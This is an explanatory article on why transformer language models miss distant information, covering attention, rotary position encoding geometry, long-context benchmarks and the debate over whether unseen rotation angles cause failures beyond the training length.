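# Why Language Models Miss Distant Information: Position Encoding and the Trade-off Between Local Precision and Long Reach

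## How attention works and how a model is told where tokens are

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Almost all such models are transformers, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Transformers now accept inputs as long as several books, yet they often fail to use a fact far back in the input, even when they easily use the same fact at close range. Some of the explanations researchers have offered involve position encoding, the method used to represent where each piece of text is in the sequence. A scheme that separates neighbouring words sharply tends to lose order or meaning over long distances, because of fairly simple geometry in the attention mechanism.

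### Tokens, queries, keys and values

A transformer works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of Meta's Llama 4 Scout has 202,048 entries, according to *Short Data, Long Context* (Huber, Chang and colleagues, 2026). The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a small feed-forward network, which transforms each vector separately, and attention, which is the only part that moves information between tokens. Information from a sentence fifty pages back can therefore reach the current token only through attention.

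Attention uses three learned matrices to turn each token's vector into three shorter ones, called the query, the key and the value. To determine how much the token at position i should take from the token at position j, the model multiplies the query of i with the key of j, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the products. It divides this dot product by √d, where d is the number of coordinates, to get the attention score. Dot products grow with d; if the coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Vaswani and colleagues added the division because they suspected that very large scores leave almost no gradient for training.

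A function called softmax turns the scores into weights. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output for token i is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. A token that scores one point higher than another always gets e times its weight, or about 2.7 times. Position encoding both helps and harms the model by changing these differences.

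One such computation is called a head. A layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, because a head can produce only one weighted average at a time. The 2017 model had eight heads per attention layer, with 64 coordinates each. Llama 4 Scout has 40 heads in each of its 48 layers.

Models that generate text also need a causal mask. In training, the model processes all positions of a text in parallel, so without a mask it could use the next token instead of predicting it. The mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so later tokens get zero weight and each token draws only on itself and the tokens before it.

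### Why attention cannot see order by itself

The formula for the score does not include the positions i or j. Without a mask or a position encoding, the query of "paid" would be compared with the same five keys in "the auditor paid the bank" and "the bank paid the auditor". Each key would get the same score and weight in both sentences, so the output vector would be identical and the model could not tell who paid whom.

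*Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives the general proof in a few lines. If the rows of the input are shuffled, the queries, keys and values are shuffled in the same way. The table of scores keeps the same entries, with its rows and columns in the new order. Softmax handles each row separately, so the output is the old output, shuffled in the same way. This property is called permutation equivariance. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) shows by induction that adding layers does not remove it, since each layer's shuffled output is the next layer's input.

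A causal mask breaks the symmetry because the first token can attend only to itself, the second to itself and the first, and so on. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) credits the proof to Tsai and colleagues (2019). The effect takes two layers to reach the final token. In the first layer, that token sums over an unordered collection of earlier vectors. But the first layer also makes each earlier token's vector depend on the tokens before it, so the vectors entering the second layer contain some information about order. Models can learn order from this information alone, though most designs add an explicit position encoding.

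### Training length, context window and perplexity

The training length L is the length of the longest sequence used to train a model, or used in one stage of its training. It often changes between stages. Huber and colleagues, for example, trained a model of about a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens in sequences of 2,048, then on another 10 billion tokens in sequences of 128,000. Long sequences take more computation because the table of scores has an entry for every pair of tokens, so developers do most of the training on shorter ones.

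The advertised context window is the longest input that the developer says the model accepts, which is 10 million tokens for Llama 4 Scout. This guarantees that the software will run on an input of that length, but not that the model will find a given sentence in it. Reach is the distance over which a model can still find and use information, and it can be shorter than both the context window and the training length.

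Perplexity is the standard measure of how well a model predicts text, and people have often used it as evidence of reach. Lower perplexity means better prediction. To compute it, we average the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, and raise e to the result. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/N has a perplexity of N, so guessing blindly gives 10 for the ten digits and 202,048 for all the tokens in Llama 4 Scout's vocabulary.

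Perplexity is weak evidence of reach because it averages over every token, and most tokens follow from the last few sentences. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a distant fact. If a model loses that fact, and the probability it gives the right token drops from 0.9 to 0.001, perplexity rises by only about 0.7 percent. In *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026) tested Llama 2, a 2023 model with a training length of 4,096 tokens, on long strings of short arithmetic problems. They found that stretching its position encoding to cover lengths beyond training could lower perplexity below the unaltered model's even where few answers were right. At about 16,000 tokens, perplexity on the answer digits alone was around 16, which is worse than the 10 expected from guessing digits uniformly at random.

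### Absolute and relative encodings

The oldest way to tell a model the order of tokens is an absolute encoding, which labels each token with its position in the text, such as "position 137". Vaswani and colleagues added to each token's vector a second vector made of sines and cosines of its position, with wavelengths from 2π to 10,000 · 2π tokens. They chose these functions because, for any offset k, the vector for position p + k is the same linear function of the vector for position p, whatever p is. They hoped this would let the model learn to attend by distance, and thought it might also help the model handle texts longer than those it was trained on. A table of learned position vectors did about as well in their tests, but it has no vectors for positions past its last row.

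Both versions have the drawback that the attention score need not depend on the distance between tokens. They add the position vector to the token's content vector before the first layer, and the query and key matrices then act on the sum, so the score contains products of content with position as well as content with content. *Machine Learning* (2025), a set of lecture notes, concludes that adding position vectors captures nearness well but other relative patterns poorly. Relative patterns matter in language, where "the noun two words back" is a more useful notion than "the noun at position 137".

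A relative encoding puts the distance between two tokens directly into their score. In 2018 Shaw and colleagues learned a vector for each distance up to a cut-off and added it to the key. In 2020 Google's T5 model instead added a single learned number to the score for each range of distances. The scores then stay the same when the whole text shifts position, a property that absolute encodings lack, as *Equivariant non-linear maps for neural networks on homogeneous spaces* (2025) points out. However, these methods require extra computation for every pair of tokens. According to Li's survey *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026), the next method is appealing because it avoids this by expressing distance while keeping the plain dot product.

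### Rotary position embedding

That method is rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed in *RoFormer*. The Llama, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models use it. A two-dimensional example is enough to explain the whole idea.

Take one pair of coordinates from a query and the matching pair from a key, and draw each pair as an arrow in the plane. Let the query's arrow have length |q| and direction α, and the key's arrow length |k| and direction β. RoPE turns the query's arrow by the angle ωi, where i is the position of its token, and the key's arrow by ωj. The constant ω is the frequency, in radians per token (a full turn is 2π, or about 6.28 radians). After the turn the two directions are α + ωi and β + ωj. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, which gives

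|q| |k| cos(ω(i − j) + α − β).

The contribution to the score depends on the positions i and j only through the distance between the tokens, r = i − j. Moving both tokens a thousand places later turns both arrows by the same extra angle, so the contribution stays the same. RoPE is therefore a relative encoding, even though it rotates each vector according to its absolute position. It also takes little compute when a model writes a long text, because the model can rotate each key once, store it and reuse it.

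The same result in coordinates, with q = (q₁, q₂) and k = (k₁, k₂), is

(q₁k₁ + q₂k₂) cos(ωr) + (q₁k₂ − q₂k₁) sin(ωr).

The two bracketed factors depend on the tokens' content, and the cosine and sine that multiply them depend on the distance r between the tokens. At r = 0, the sine is 0 and the cosine is 1, so the score is the ordinary dot product.

A head with d coordinates has d/2 such pairs. Each is a channel, turning at its own fixed frequency

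ω_n = b^(−2n/d), for n = 0, 1, …, d/2 − 1.

The constant b is the base. Su and colleagues kept the value of 10,000 from the sinusoidal scheme, and Llama 3 uses 500,000. Because b⁰ = 1, the first channel turns one radian per token for any base. Each later channel turns at b^(−2/d) times the speed of the one before it, so a larger base slows every channel except the first. Most methods for adapting a trained model to longer texts work by rescaling, which means lowering some or all of the frequencies.

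The score of the head is the sum of the channels:

S(r) = Σ A_n cos(ω_n r + φ_n).

The amplitude A_n is the product of the two arrow lengths in channel n, divided by √d, and the phase φ_n is the original angle between the arrows. Both come from the content of the two tokens. Training can therefore make a channel matter more or less by lengthening or shortening its arrows, but it cannot change how fast the channel turns.

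### Field and resolution

How much can one channel register about distance? Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie answer with a quantity they call positional contrast. In a channel of frequency ω, each distance r corresponds to a point on the unit circle, at the angle ωr. The contrast between that distance and distance zero is

1 − cos(ωr).

The contrast starts at 0, grows as the point moves away from its start, and reaches its maximum of 2 at ωr = π, when the point is opposite its start. It then shrinks again. Up to half a turn, greater distance always means greater contrast. Beyond that, a near token and a far one can have the same contrast, so the channel no longer orders them by distance. The channel's field is the range over which this order is unambiguous, π/ω.

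Any wave of the form A cos(ωr + φ) rises or falls for at most half a turn before reversing, so no choice of query and key can extend the range. The limit therefore doesn't come from measuring everything against distance zero.

A channel's resolution depends on how far away a token must be before the contrast reaches τ, the smallest value that counts as noticeable. Solving 1 − cos(ωr) = τ for r gives a distance of arccos(1 − τ)/ω, or about 0.45/ω tokens when τ = 0.1. A fast channel has fine resolution because it reaches the threshold within one token, while a slow channel may need hundreds or thousands of tokens.

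A channel's field and its smallest noticeable distance are each a constant divided by its frequency ω, so their ratio, π/arccos(1 − τ), doesn't depend on frequency. At τ = 0.1, the field is about seven times the smallest noticeable distance in every channel. Halving the frequency doubles both. Since frequency is the only adjustable number in a channel, no channel can combine a wide field with fine resolution.

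Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie derive a rule from this. If everything relevant to a prediction lies within the last W tokens, a channel's frequency ω must satisfy ωW ≤ π to keep those tokens in order. Within that limit a higher frequency always gives more contrast, so the best frequency is the highest one allowed, ω = π/W. Channels that cover wider spans must therefore be slower. Ordinary text contains links at many scales, from adjacent words to whole chapters, so the rule gives a different best frequency for each scale rather than one for language as a whole.

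### A worked example

Llama 2 had heads with d = 128, a base of b = 10,000 and a training length of L = 4,096. Each head therefore has 64 channels, numbered 0 to 63, and each channel turns about 13 percent more slowly than the one before. The table shows five of them over a text of 4,096 tokens. The last column gives the maximum amount a channel's contribution can change when the key moves by one token, for an amplitude of 1.

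| Channel n | Radians per token | Turns in 4,096 tokens | Field in tokens | Largest change per one-token shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 652 | 3.1 | 0.96 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 65 | 31 | 0.10 |
| 32 | 0.01 | 6.5 | 314 | 0.010 |
| 48 | 0.001 | 0.65 | 3,142 | 0.0010 |
| 63 | 0.0001155 | 0.075 | 27,205 | 0.00012 |

The fastest channel repeats after about 6.3 tokens. It separates a token from its neighbour as clearly as any channel can, but it is useless for telling a short distance from a long one. At a distance of 44 tokens, it has made seven full turns plus 0.018 radian, so a key that far back scores almost exactly as it would in this channel at distance zero.

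The slowest channel rotates only about 0.47 radian over the entire text, less than a tenth of a turn. Its field is more than six times the length of the text, so near and far tokens are never confused. But at the threshold of τ = 0.1, this channel registers no distance until a token is some 3,900 places back.

The last column of the table comes from the geometry of the circle. A shift of one token moves the point on the circle by the angle ω, and the straight line between the old and new points has length 2 sin(ω/2). The contribution can change by at most this length times the amplitude. The length is 0.96 for the fastest channel and 0.00012 for the slowest, which is about 8,300 times smaller. Wu, Du and Peng (2026) use the same bound, written with complex numbers, in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*.

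We call a channel fast if it turns many times over the context, and slow if it does not complete a single turn. In Llama 2 at its training length, eighteen of the 64 channels are slow, numbers 46 to 63. Li reports the same count as 36 of the 128 coordinates, two per channel. If all channels have equal amplitude, these eighteen together can shift the score by at most 0.009 when a key moves one place, about a hundredth of what channel 0 can do alone. The fastest channel that can keep all 4,096 positions in order by itself is channel 50, which can shift the score by at most 0.00075 for the same move.

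Longer contexts and larger bases widen the gap between the number of turns the fastest and slowest channels make. For Llama 3's base of 500,000 and a text of 32,768 tokens, Wu, Du and Peng report more than 5,215 turns for the fastest channel and about a hundredth of a turn for the slowest.

### What a head can do with all its channels

A head has both high- and low-frequency channels, so it may seem able to combine precision with long reach. A clock does this with a precise second hand that repeats every minute and a less precise hour hand that repeats every twelve hours. Together, they give the time to the second over half a day. Li uses this analogy with several clocks to explain why position encodings contain many frequencies.

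Someone reading a clock looks at each hand separately, but an attention head adds all its channels into a single score, and softmax receives only that sum. The sum can rise and fall as distance grows. Su and colleagues counted decay with distance among RoPE's useful properties, but Li cautions that this is a tendency of many frequencies combined, not a guarantee for a given query and key. Huber and colleagues fed a model the same 2,048-token passage 64 times in a row and compared the query vectors at matching places. The copies were identical before rotation. After rotation, their similarity to the first copy fell considerably, and it went up and down with distance rather than declining steadily.

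A small calculation shows how the two demands conflict when the channels are added together. Suppose that a query should score a right key above a wrong one, and that the slow channels give the right key a lead of one point at any distance. Suppose also that, to distinguish neighbouring positions, the head needs a one-token shift to be able to change a key's score by half a point. The slow channels cannot supply that change, and the fastest channel can do so only with an amplitude of at least 0.52. But a channel of that amplitude adds anything from −0.52 to +0.52, depending on the distance. At some distances it will raise the wrong key's score and lower the right key's by nearly the full amount, a swing of up to 1.04 points, which puts the wrong key ahead even though the content of the tokens is the same. Halving the amplitude keeps the right key ahead at every distance, but a one-token shift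 then changes the score by at most a quarter of a point.

Wu, Du and Peng call the first failure semantic reversal: a change in distance alone gives the wrong key the higher score. The second is positional insensitivity, in which moving a key by one token changes its score too little to matter. Putting more weight on the fast channels makes insensitivity less likely but reversal more likely, and putting more weight on the slow channels does the opposite. A rotary head that distinguishes sharply between neighbouring tokens therefore ranks keys less consistently at long range.

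## What fails at long distance, and how it is measured

Language models fail on long inputs in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is a collapse in prediction past the training length. In 2023, Chen and colleagues at Meta tested LLaMA 7B, which has a training length of 2,048 tokens, on passages from books. *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Positional Interpolation* reports that the model's perplexity was about 7 at 2,048 tokens and over 1,000 at 4,096. A model with a perplexity of 1,000 can't even predict words that follow from the previous sentence, so this failure isn't limited to distant information.

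The other failure is gradual and happens within the training length. The model still writes fluently and answers questions about the last page, and its perplexity hardly changes, but it finds facts from further back less often. A question about the final paragraph usually distinguishes the two failures, because a collapsed model gets even that wrong. Developers now rescale the position encoding or train on longer sequences before they advertise a longer window, so most current tests measure gradual loss.

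### Distance, length and distractors

A long-context test can get harder because the relevant fact is further from the question, the text is longer, or the text contains more distractors, which are passages similar enough to the right one to be mistaken for it. Most benchmarks increase all three together.

Suppose a text of 8,000 tokens consists of short biographies, and a question at the end asks where one person was born. The right biography is halfway through, 4,000 tokens back. If we add biographies until the text is twice as long and keep the right one halfway through, the distance doubles to 8,000 tokens, the length to 16,000, and the number of wrong birthplaces also doubles. If the model's accuracy then drops from 90 to 70 percent, any of the three changes could be responsible.

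Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, describe a fact's position by its depth, which runs from 0 at the start of the text to 1 just before the question. In a text of T tokens, the distance r from the fact to the question is about (1 − depth) × T. A chart that compares texts of 8,000 and 128,000 tokens "at depth 0.5" therefore compares distances of about 4,000 and 64,000 tokens.

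Better designs change one quantity at a time. A researcher can change only the length by adding unrelated text before the fact, without changing anything after it. They can change only the distractors by replacing neutral passages with confusing ones of the same length. Distance is harder to isolate, because moving the fact within a fixed text changes its distance from both the question and the start, and the causal mask can make the start special under any position encoding.

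### The 2023 "lost in the middle" experiment

The best-known test that moved a fact through a fixed text is *Lost in the Middle* (2023), by Liu and colleagues. They took 2,655 real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia. For each query, they gave the model 10, 20 or 30 short passages and varied the position of the one passage that contained the answer. The others were distractors that a search system had ranked as relevant.

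With 20 passages, or about 4,000 tokens, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8 percent of the questions correctly when the answer was in the first passage, 53.8 percent when it was in the tenth and 63.2 percent when it was in the last. With no passages, it answered 56.1 percent correctly from memory, slightly more than when the answer was in the tenth passage. With only the passage containing the answer, it reached 88.3 percent.

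The number of passages was the same at all three positions, so neither length nor distractors can explain the differences between them. A steady decline with distance can't explain them either, because results were best when the relevant passage was farthest away. MPT-30B-Instruct, which lowers each attention score in proportion to distance instead of using rotary encoding, also did slightly worse when the passage was away from the two ends.

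In a second task, Liu and colleagues replaced ordinary language with lists of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers, and asked the models for the partner of one identifier. Several models struggled with the longer lists, often most when the pair was in the middle. This dip was common in 2023 but not inevitable, since Anthropic's Claude 1.3 was nearly perfect on every list.

According to Rizwan and colleagues, Baker and colleagues later showed that the U shape persists when a question requires several separate facts, and Hengle and colleagues found a larger drop in languages other than English. Rizwan and colleagues add that large models reading natural text usually recall the end of the text better than the beginning, the reverse of the pattern in GPT-3.5-Turbo. They measure this imbalance with the recency gap, which is recall in the last quarter of the text minus recall in the first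 quarter, and they interpret a gap near zero as even reading. But a U with two equally high ends also has a gap of zero, so recall in the middle should be reported alongside it.

### What each kind of test can show

A single-needle test checks whether a model can retrieve one fact hidden at a chosen depth in a long text. Greg Kamradt popularized the format in November 2023. He inserted a sentence about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park into a collection of Paul Graham's essays, then asked GPT-4 for the best thing to do in San Francisco. Recall began to fall above about 73,000 tokens, mainly when the sentence was in the first half of the text but not at the very start. Strong models now score almost perfectly on this kind of test.

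Passing the needle-in-a-haystack test shows that a model can retrieve information from that distance under easy conditions. The question repeats words from the needle, and nothing else in the essays resembles the needle, so its tokens can have much higher attention scores than the rest. Even if distance removed much of that difference, an attention head could still find the sentence.

**Several needles.** Adding similar needles makes the lead smaller. OpenAI's MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) is a widely used test of this kind. The model receives a long synthetic conversation in which a user asks for many pieces of writing, some more than once, and must then reproduce one particular piece. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* gives the example "Return the 2nd poem about tapirs". Every tapir poem matches that request equally well by topic, so the model has to know their order.

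MRCR therefore tests order more than a single-needle test does, but only coarsely. The poems are far apart, so the model doesn't need to distinguish position 40,000 from position 40,001. It may not need to compare distant positions at all when it answers. As it processes the second poem, it can attend back to the first and store a label marking this one as the second. It can then use that label to find the right poem when it reaches the final question.

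Modarressi and colleagues built *NoLiMa* (2025) to test whether models can find a relevant sentence, or needle, in a long text when it shares no useful words with the question. One needle states that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. To connect the two, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. At 32,000 tokens, eleven of the thirteen models tested scored less than half of what they had scored on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the best at the time, fell from 99.3 to 69.7 percent.

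These models could make the association at short range, so the losses came from the longer text. Modarressi and colleagues also compared needles at the same distance from the end of texts of different lengths. On questions that needed an extra step of association, accuracy fell as the texts got longer. That drop is hard to attribute to RoPE, since the relative rotation was the same in each text.

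RULER (Hsieh et al., 2024) combines 13 synthetic and question-answering tasks at lengths from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Several are needle tests with varying numbers of keys and values. In the tracing task, the text assigns a number to a variable, assigns that variable to another one much later, and so on, and the model must list every variable that holds the number. Because errors compound along the chain, a model that follows each link 95 percent of the time completes four links only 81 percent of the time, so a small loss per link shows up as a large loss in the final score.

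In the aggregation tasks, the model must find the most common words in a long list. The answer has no single location, so the score doesn't measure how far away a fact was when the model missed it. The model may also just count badly. When Hsieh and colleagues tested GPT-4, its average score over all tasks fell from 96.6 at 4K tokens to 81.2 at 128K. Such an average is useful for comparing models, but it is a poor guide to why they fail unless the score for each task is reported too.

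**The item just before or after a target.** The most direct behavioural test of fine order at long range is to ask a model for an item's neighbour, such as the name right after "Okafor" in a list of 2,000 names. The test works best when paired with a question about the item itself. For example, a researcher can give each name a code number and ask for either Okafor's code or the next name. The text, distance, length and distractors are nearly identical for both questions, so a model that gets the codes right and the neighbours wrong can still find the right place but can't recover the order around it.

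But a correct answer doesn't prove that any head can distinguish adjacent positions from 10,000 tokens away. As the model processes each name, an early layer can attend one place back and copy in information about the previous name. A later layer can then use content to find the name labeled "comes after Okafor". In 2022, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described a pair of heads that works this way and called the later one an induction head. Only the first step needs precise positions, and it works at a distance of one. A model with poor resolution at long range can therefore still pass if it recorded the local order as it processed the list.

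### Scores in 2026

On retrieval tests, the strongest models now decline only after several hundred thousand tokens. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports results on the eight-needle version of MRCR. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the current GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100.0 percent on inputs of 256K to 512K tokens and 96.3 percent on inputs of 512K to 1M. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5 and 73.8 percent, so the drop between the two ranges shrank from 17.7 points to 3.7. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation page lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input.

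Open-weight models decline earlier. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes the MRCR performance of its million-token models as highly stable up to 128K, with a visible decline beyond that. At 1M, the larger model, V4-Pro, scored 83.5 at its highest reasoning effort. DeepSeek ran the same test on two competitors from earlier in the year and got 92.9 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 76.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model that retrieves well from a million tokens does not necessarily use them well. On CorpusQA, a question-answering test that DeepSeek considers closer to real use, all three scored lower at 1M, with 62.0 for V4-Pro, 71.7 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 53.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

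Developers don't always publish scores by length. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that its model scores 94.6 on RULER "out to 256K". The model's training length is 128K, which the developers extend to 256K with YaRN, a form of rescaling. The score is high, but a single figure for the whole range doesn't show whether performance drops beyond the training length.

Smaller models are more useful for a controlled comparison. The OneRec Team at the Chinese video company Kuaishou trained several models of 1.9 billion parameters for its *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026). Each model trained on 250 billion tokens in sequences of 8K, then on 50 billion each at 32K, 64K and 128K. The team raised the rotary base from 10,000 to 1,000,000 after the 8K stage. The models differed in their attention layers. Their RULER scores were as follows.

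| Attention design | 4K | 32K | 64K | 128K | Points lost from 4K to 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer | 76.08 | 69.06 | 65.32 | 48.75 | 27.33 |
| Three layers in four see only a window of recent tokens | 74.54 | 67.86 | 63.03 | 56.64 | 17.90 |
| Three layers in four use a fixed-size memory instead of softmax attention | 79.83 | 70.41 | 69.39 | 59.87 | 19.96 |
| Three layers in four see recent tokens and learned summaries of older text | 80.65 | 72.30 | 69.95 | 65.35 | 15.30 |
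| Every layer sees recent tokens and learned summaries of older text | 70.44 | 62.54 | 57.13 | 39.29 | 31.15 |

Every length in the table is within the training length, so the scores decline gradually rather than collapse, but most of the loss comes at the end. The full-attention model lost 10.8 points over the four doublings from 4K to 64K, then 16.6 points in the last doubling. The team also continued training an existing model, Qwen3-4B, with full attention on another 85 billion tokens in sequences of up to 128K. That model started much higher, at 92.88, and fell to 65.86, again a loss of about 27 points. Unfamiliar tasks probably don't explain the loss, because the training data included sequences in the style of long-context benchmarks.

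### Why a falling curve does not identify the cause

A position encoding that works badly at long range would produce a curve like the one for full attention, but the curve could also fall if the encoding worked perfectly. If a head scores the right token ten points above every other token, at any distance, softmax gives that token a weight of e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + N), where N is the number of other tokens. The weight is about 0.85 with 4,000 other tokens and about 0.15 with 128,000. The head therefore passes on much less of the fact in the longer text, even though distance plays no part in the calculation.

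Limited training at long distances could also explain the steep drop in the last doubling. In the Kuaishou schedule, only an eighth of the training tokens came in sequences of 128K. Within such a sequence, only a quarter of all token pairs are more than 64K apart, because tokens in the first half have nothing that far behind them. The drop fits this explanation about as well as it fits a weakness of RoPE.

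The other rows of the table don't show whether crowding or position encoding is to blame. Three of the four alternative designs lost fewer points than full attention on the same training schedule, but most of their layers handle fewer tokens at a time, and the designs also use positions differently. A layer that attends only to a window of recent tokens never compares rotations across 100,000 positions, and a fixed-size memory takes in tokens one after another, so it can register order without rotation.

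Qiu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by adding a small gate that lets an attention head output almost nothing when it finds nothing useful. According to Rizwan and colleagues, Qiu's group extended models with and without the gate past their training length, and at 128K tokens the gated model scored 58.8 on RULER, against 31.7 for the ungated one. The gate isn't a position encoding, so changing another part of the model can remove much of the shortfall at long range. The gate may still have helped by making the model more tolerant of altered rotations.

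Scores also depend on how much the model reasons. At 1M tokens, DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 83.5 on MRCR at its highest reasoning effort and 44.7 when it answered without reasoning first. The weights and position encoding were the same in both cases, so the encoding alone can't determine the score at a given length. A model that reasons can search the text repeatedly and copy what it finds into its notes, where the fact is only a few hundred tokens away. This can work around weak long-range attention without repairing it, so a high score with reasoning doesn't show that the encoding is harmless. GPT-6 Astra's nearly flat curve is therefore good evidence of what the whole system can do, but weaker evidence about its attention heads.

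To test the encoding itself, a researcher has to change the positions and nothing else. This is possible with RoPE because the software supplies the position numbers. For example, the researcher can give a 4,000-token text to a model with a training length of 128,000 and number the question at the end as if it began at position 60,000. Every fact is then 56,000 positions further from the question, but the words, the number of tokens and the distractors are the same, so crowding can't explain a fall in accuracy. The fall could still come from the geometry of the rotations, from training that rarely included such distances, or from the sudden jump in numbering, which may never have occurred in training.

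## The view that unseen rotations cause the failure

The most common explanation for the collapse past the training length is that long inputs rotate some channels to angles that never occurred in training. The distance r between two tokens affects a rotary head's scores only through the angles ω_n r. Training on texts of L tokens shapes the queries and keys so that scores work for angles from 0 to ω_n L, but it never corrects scores at larger angles. *Jet-Long* (2026) still lists this as one of two reasons why rotary models fail beyond their training window, along with attention spreading over more tokens.

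### Which channels meet new angles

Angles repeat after a full turn. Once a channel has turned by 2π within the training length, every greater distance brings it back to a part of the circle that training covered. A channel that falls short of a full turn leaves an arc of the circle unvisited, and longer texts push it into that arc. The dividing line is ω_n L = 2π, which gives

n = (d/2) · ln(L/2π) / ln b.

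For Llama 2 the cutoff is 45.03, so its eighteen slow channels are at risk. Llama 3 8B has a training length of 8,192 and a base of 500,000, which gives a cutoff of 34.98 and leaves 29 of its 64 channels short of a full turn. *CoPE* (2026) uses the same cutoff and treats every channel beyond it as unstable at new lengths.

Over Llama 2's training length of 4,096 tokens, channel 55 turns 1.5 radians, so the cosine that multiplies its content term falls from 1 to 0.07 but stays positive. Over 8,192 tokens it turns 3 radians and the cosine reaches −0.99. At that distance, a match between query and key that always raised the score in training lowers it. *Beyond Real* (2025) attributes poor performance on long texts to sign changes like this one. It adds a second set of attention scores, rotated a quarter turn, so that more channels produce both signs during training.

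Some of the best evidence for this view comes from changing the rotation frequencies and measuring how the point of collapse shifts. *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation* (2023) reports that Llama 2, after fine-tuning on 4,000-token texts with a larger base, kept a steady perplexity up to a clear limit and then got much worse. With bases above 600,000, the limit was beyond 100,000 tokens. The geometry predicts a limit of about that size, since at a base of 600,000 none of Llama 2's slow channels leaves the range of angles it covered in pre-training until about 78,000 tokens. According to Li, fine-tuning with a smaller base can help as well. This fits an explanation based on coverage better than one based on slower rotation, because a smaller base lets more channels complete their turn within the training length.

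The formula separates safe channels from unsafe ones too sharply. A fast channel's period is not a whole number of tokens, so new distances produce angles that fall between those seen in training. Wu, Du and Peng credit this observation to Resonance RoPE, a 2024 method. Even if every fast channel has covered its full circle in training, a distance beyond L produces a combination of angles across channels that did not occur in training.

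### Why one bad score can ruin the whole output

Unseen angles occur only between tokens that are far apart, so they don't obviously explain why a collapsed model also fails on the last page. Chen and colleagues describe a model with a training length of 2,048 that gets a question at position 3,000. It could use neither the evidence at position 0 nor the evidence at position 2,900, although only position 0 was farther from the question than the training length.

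The softmax explains why the model can miss even nearby evidence. The score between the question and evidence 100 tokens back is unchanged, but the same softmax includes hundreds of keys at distances above 2,048. If a few of those keys get very high scores by accident, they take weight away from the nearby evidence.

Chen and colleagues also showed how such accidents can arise. A head's score is a sum of 64 waves, which can fit almost any curve over a limited range if their amplitudes and phases are free. They picked random points between −1 and 1 at distances up to 2,048 and fitted the sum to them by least squares. The fitted curve stayed roughly between −1 and 1 within that range but could exceed 8,000 outside it. Almost every random set of points gave the same result.

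This shows that small scores within the training length do not guarantee small scores beyond it, but not that real heads behave this way. A head's score can never exceed the sum of its amplitudes, so a score of 8,000 requires very large amplitudes that happen to cancel throughout the training range. Least squares does not limit the amplitudes, so it can produce such a fit. When Chen and colleagues penalised large amplitudes, the curve outside the range could stay about as small as inside it.

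### LM-Infinite's three factors

Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LM-Infinite*, looked for the explosion in Llama 2. They ran the model on scientific papers cut to 8,000 tokens and recorded the highest attention score in each head. The average of these maxima rose well above its earlier level after 4,000 tokens. Perplexity rose from 3.8 at 4,000 tokens to about 8,500 at 8,000.

They attributed the failure to three factors, the first of which is unseen distances. They supported it with a theorem about any relative encoding. Suppose that a head's scores separate the possible distances into α distinguishable groups, that ε is the smallest difference that counts, and that p measures the complexity of the functions from which the scores come. The largest score then has a size of at least

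(α/2)^(1/(2p)) · ε/(4e).

If α grows without limit as texts get longer, the largest score must also grow without limit. Only a limited number of functions of limited complexity can be distinguished within a fixed range of values, so a head needs a wider range of scores to distinguish more distances.

The theorem is correct but explains little of the measurement. Han and colleagues put p for a rotary head at no more than twice the number of coordinates, or 256 when d = 128. At that value, doubling the number of distinguishable distances raises the guaranteed minimum by about 0.14 percent, far less than the jump at 4,000 tokens. In a rotary head whose queries and keys have fixed norms, the sum of the amplitudes also caps the score at every distance. Such a head can't satisfy the theorem's premise at every context length, so at some point it stops separating new distances instead of producing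 ever larger scores.

The second factor is the number of tokens. If all scores lie between −B and B, the entropy of the attention weights, which measures how widely they spread, is at least ln N − 2B for N tokens. Each doubling of the text adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to this minimum, so the entropy grows slowly but without limit. The third factor is the special status of the first few tokens. Han and colleagues plotted the vectors leaving Llama 2's second layer and found that those of roughly the first 25 tokens lay far from all the others. Dropping these tokens to save memory changes the mixture that the model's later layers receive.

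Their remedy needs no training. Each token attends only to the first few tokens of the text and the most recent L tokens, and the method caps all distances at L. Llama 2's perplexity at 8,000 tokens then fell from about 8,500 to 3.3, and its prediction loss stayed low and steady on a 200-million-token sequence. Almost all of those 200 million tokens were masked at any moment, so this result does not mean that the model could use them all.

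Removing parts of the method was more informative. In the original LLaMA, capping the distance without masking the middle made performance decline steadily, while masking the middle without capping the distance made it collapse immediately. In the second case, only the first few tokens were at unseen distances, because everything else in view was within the training length. A few keys at new angles were therefore enough to break the model.

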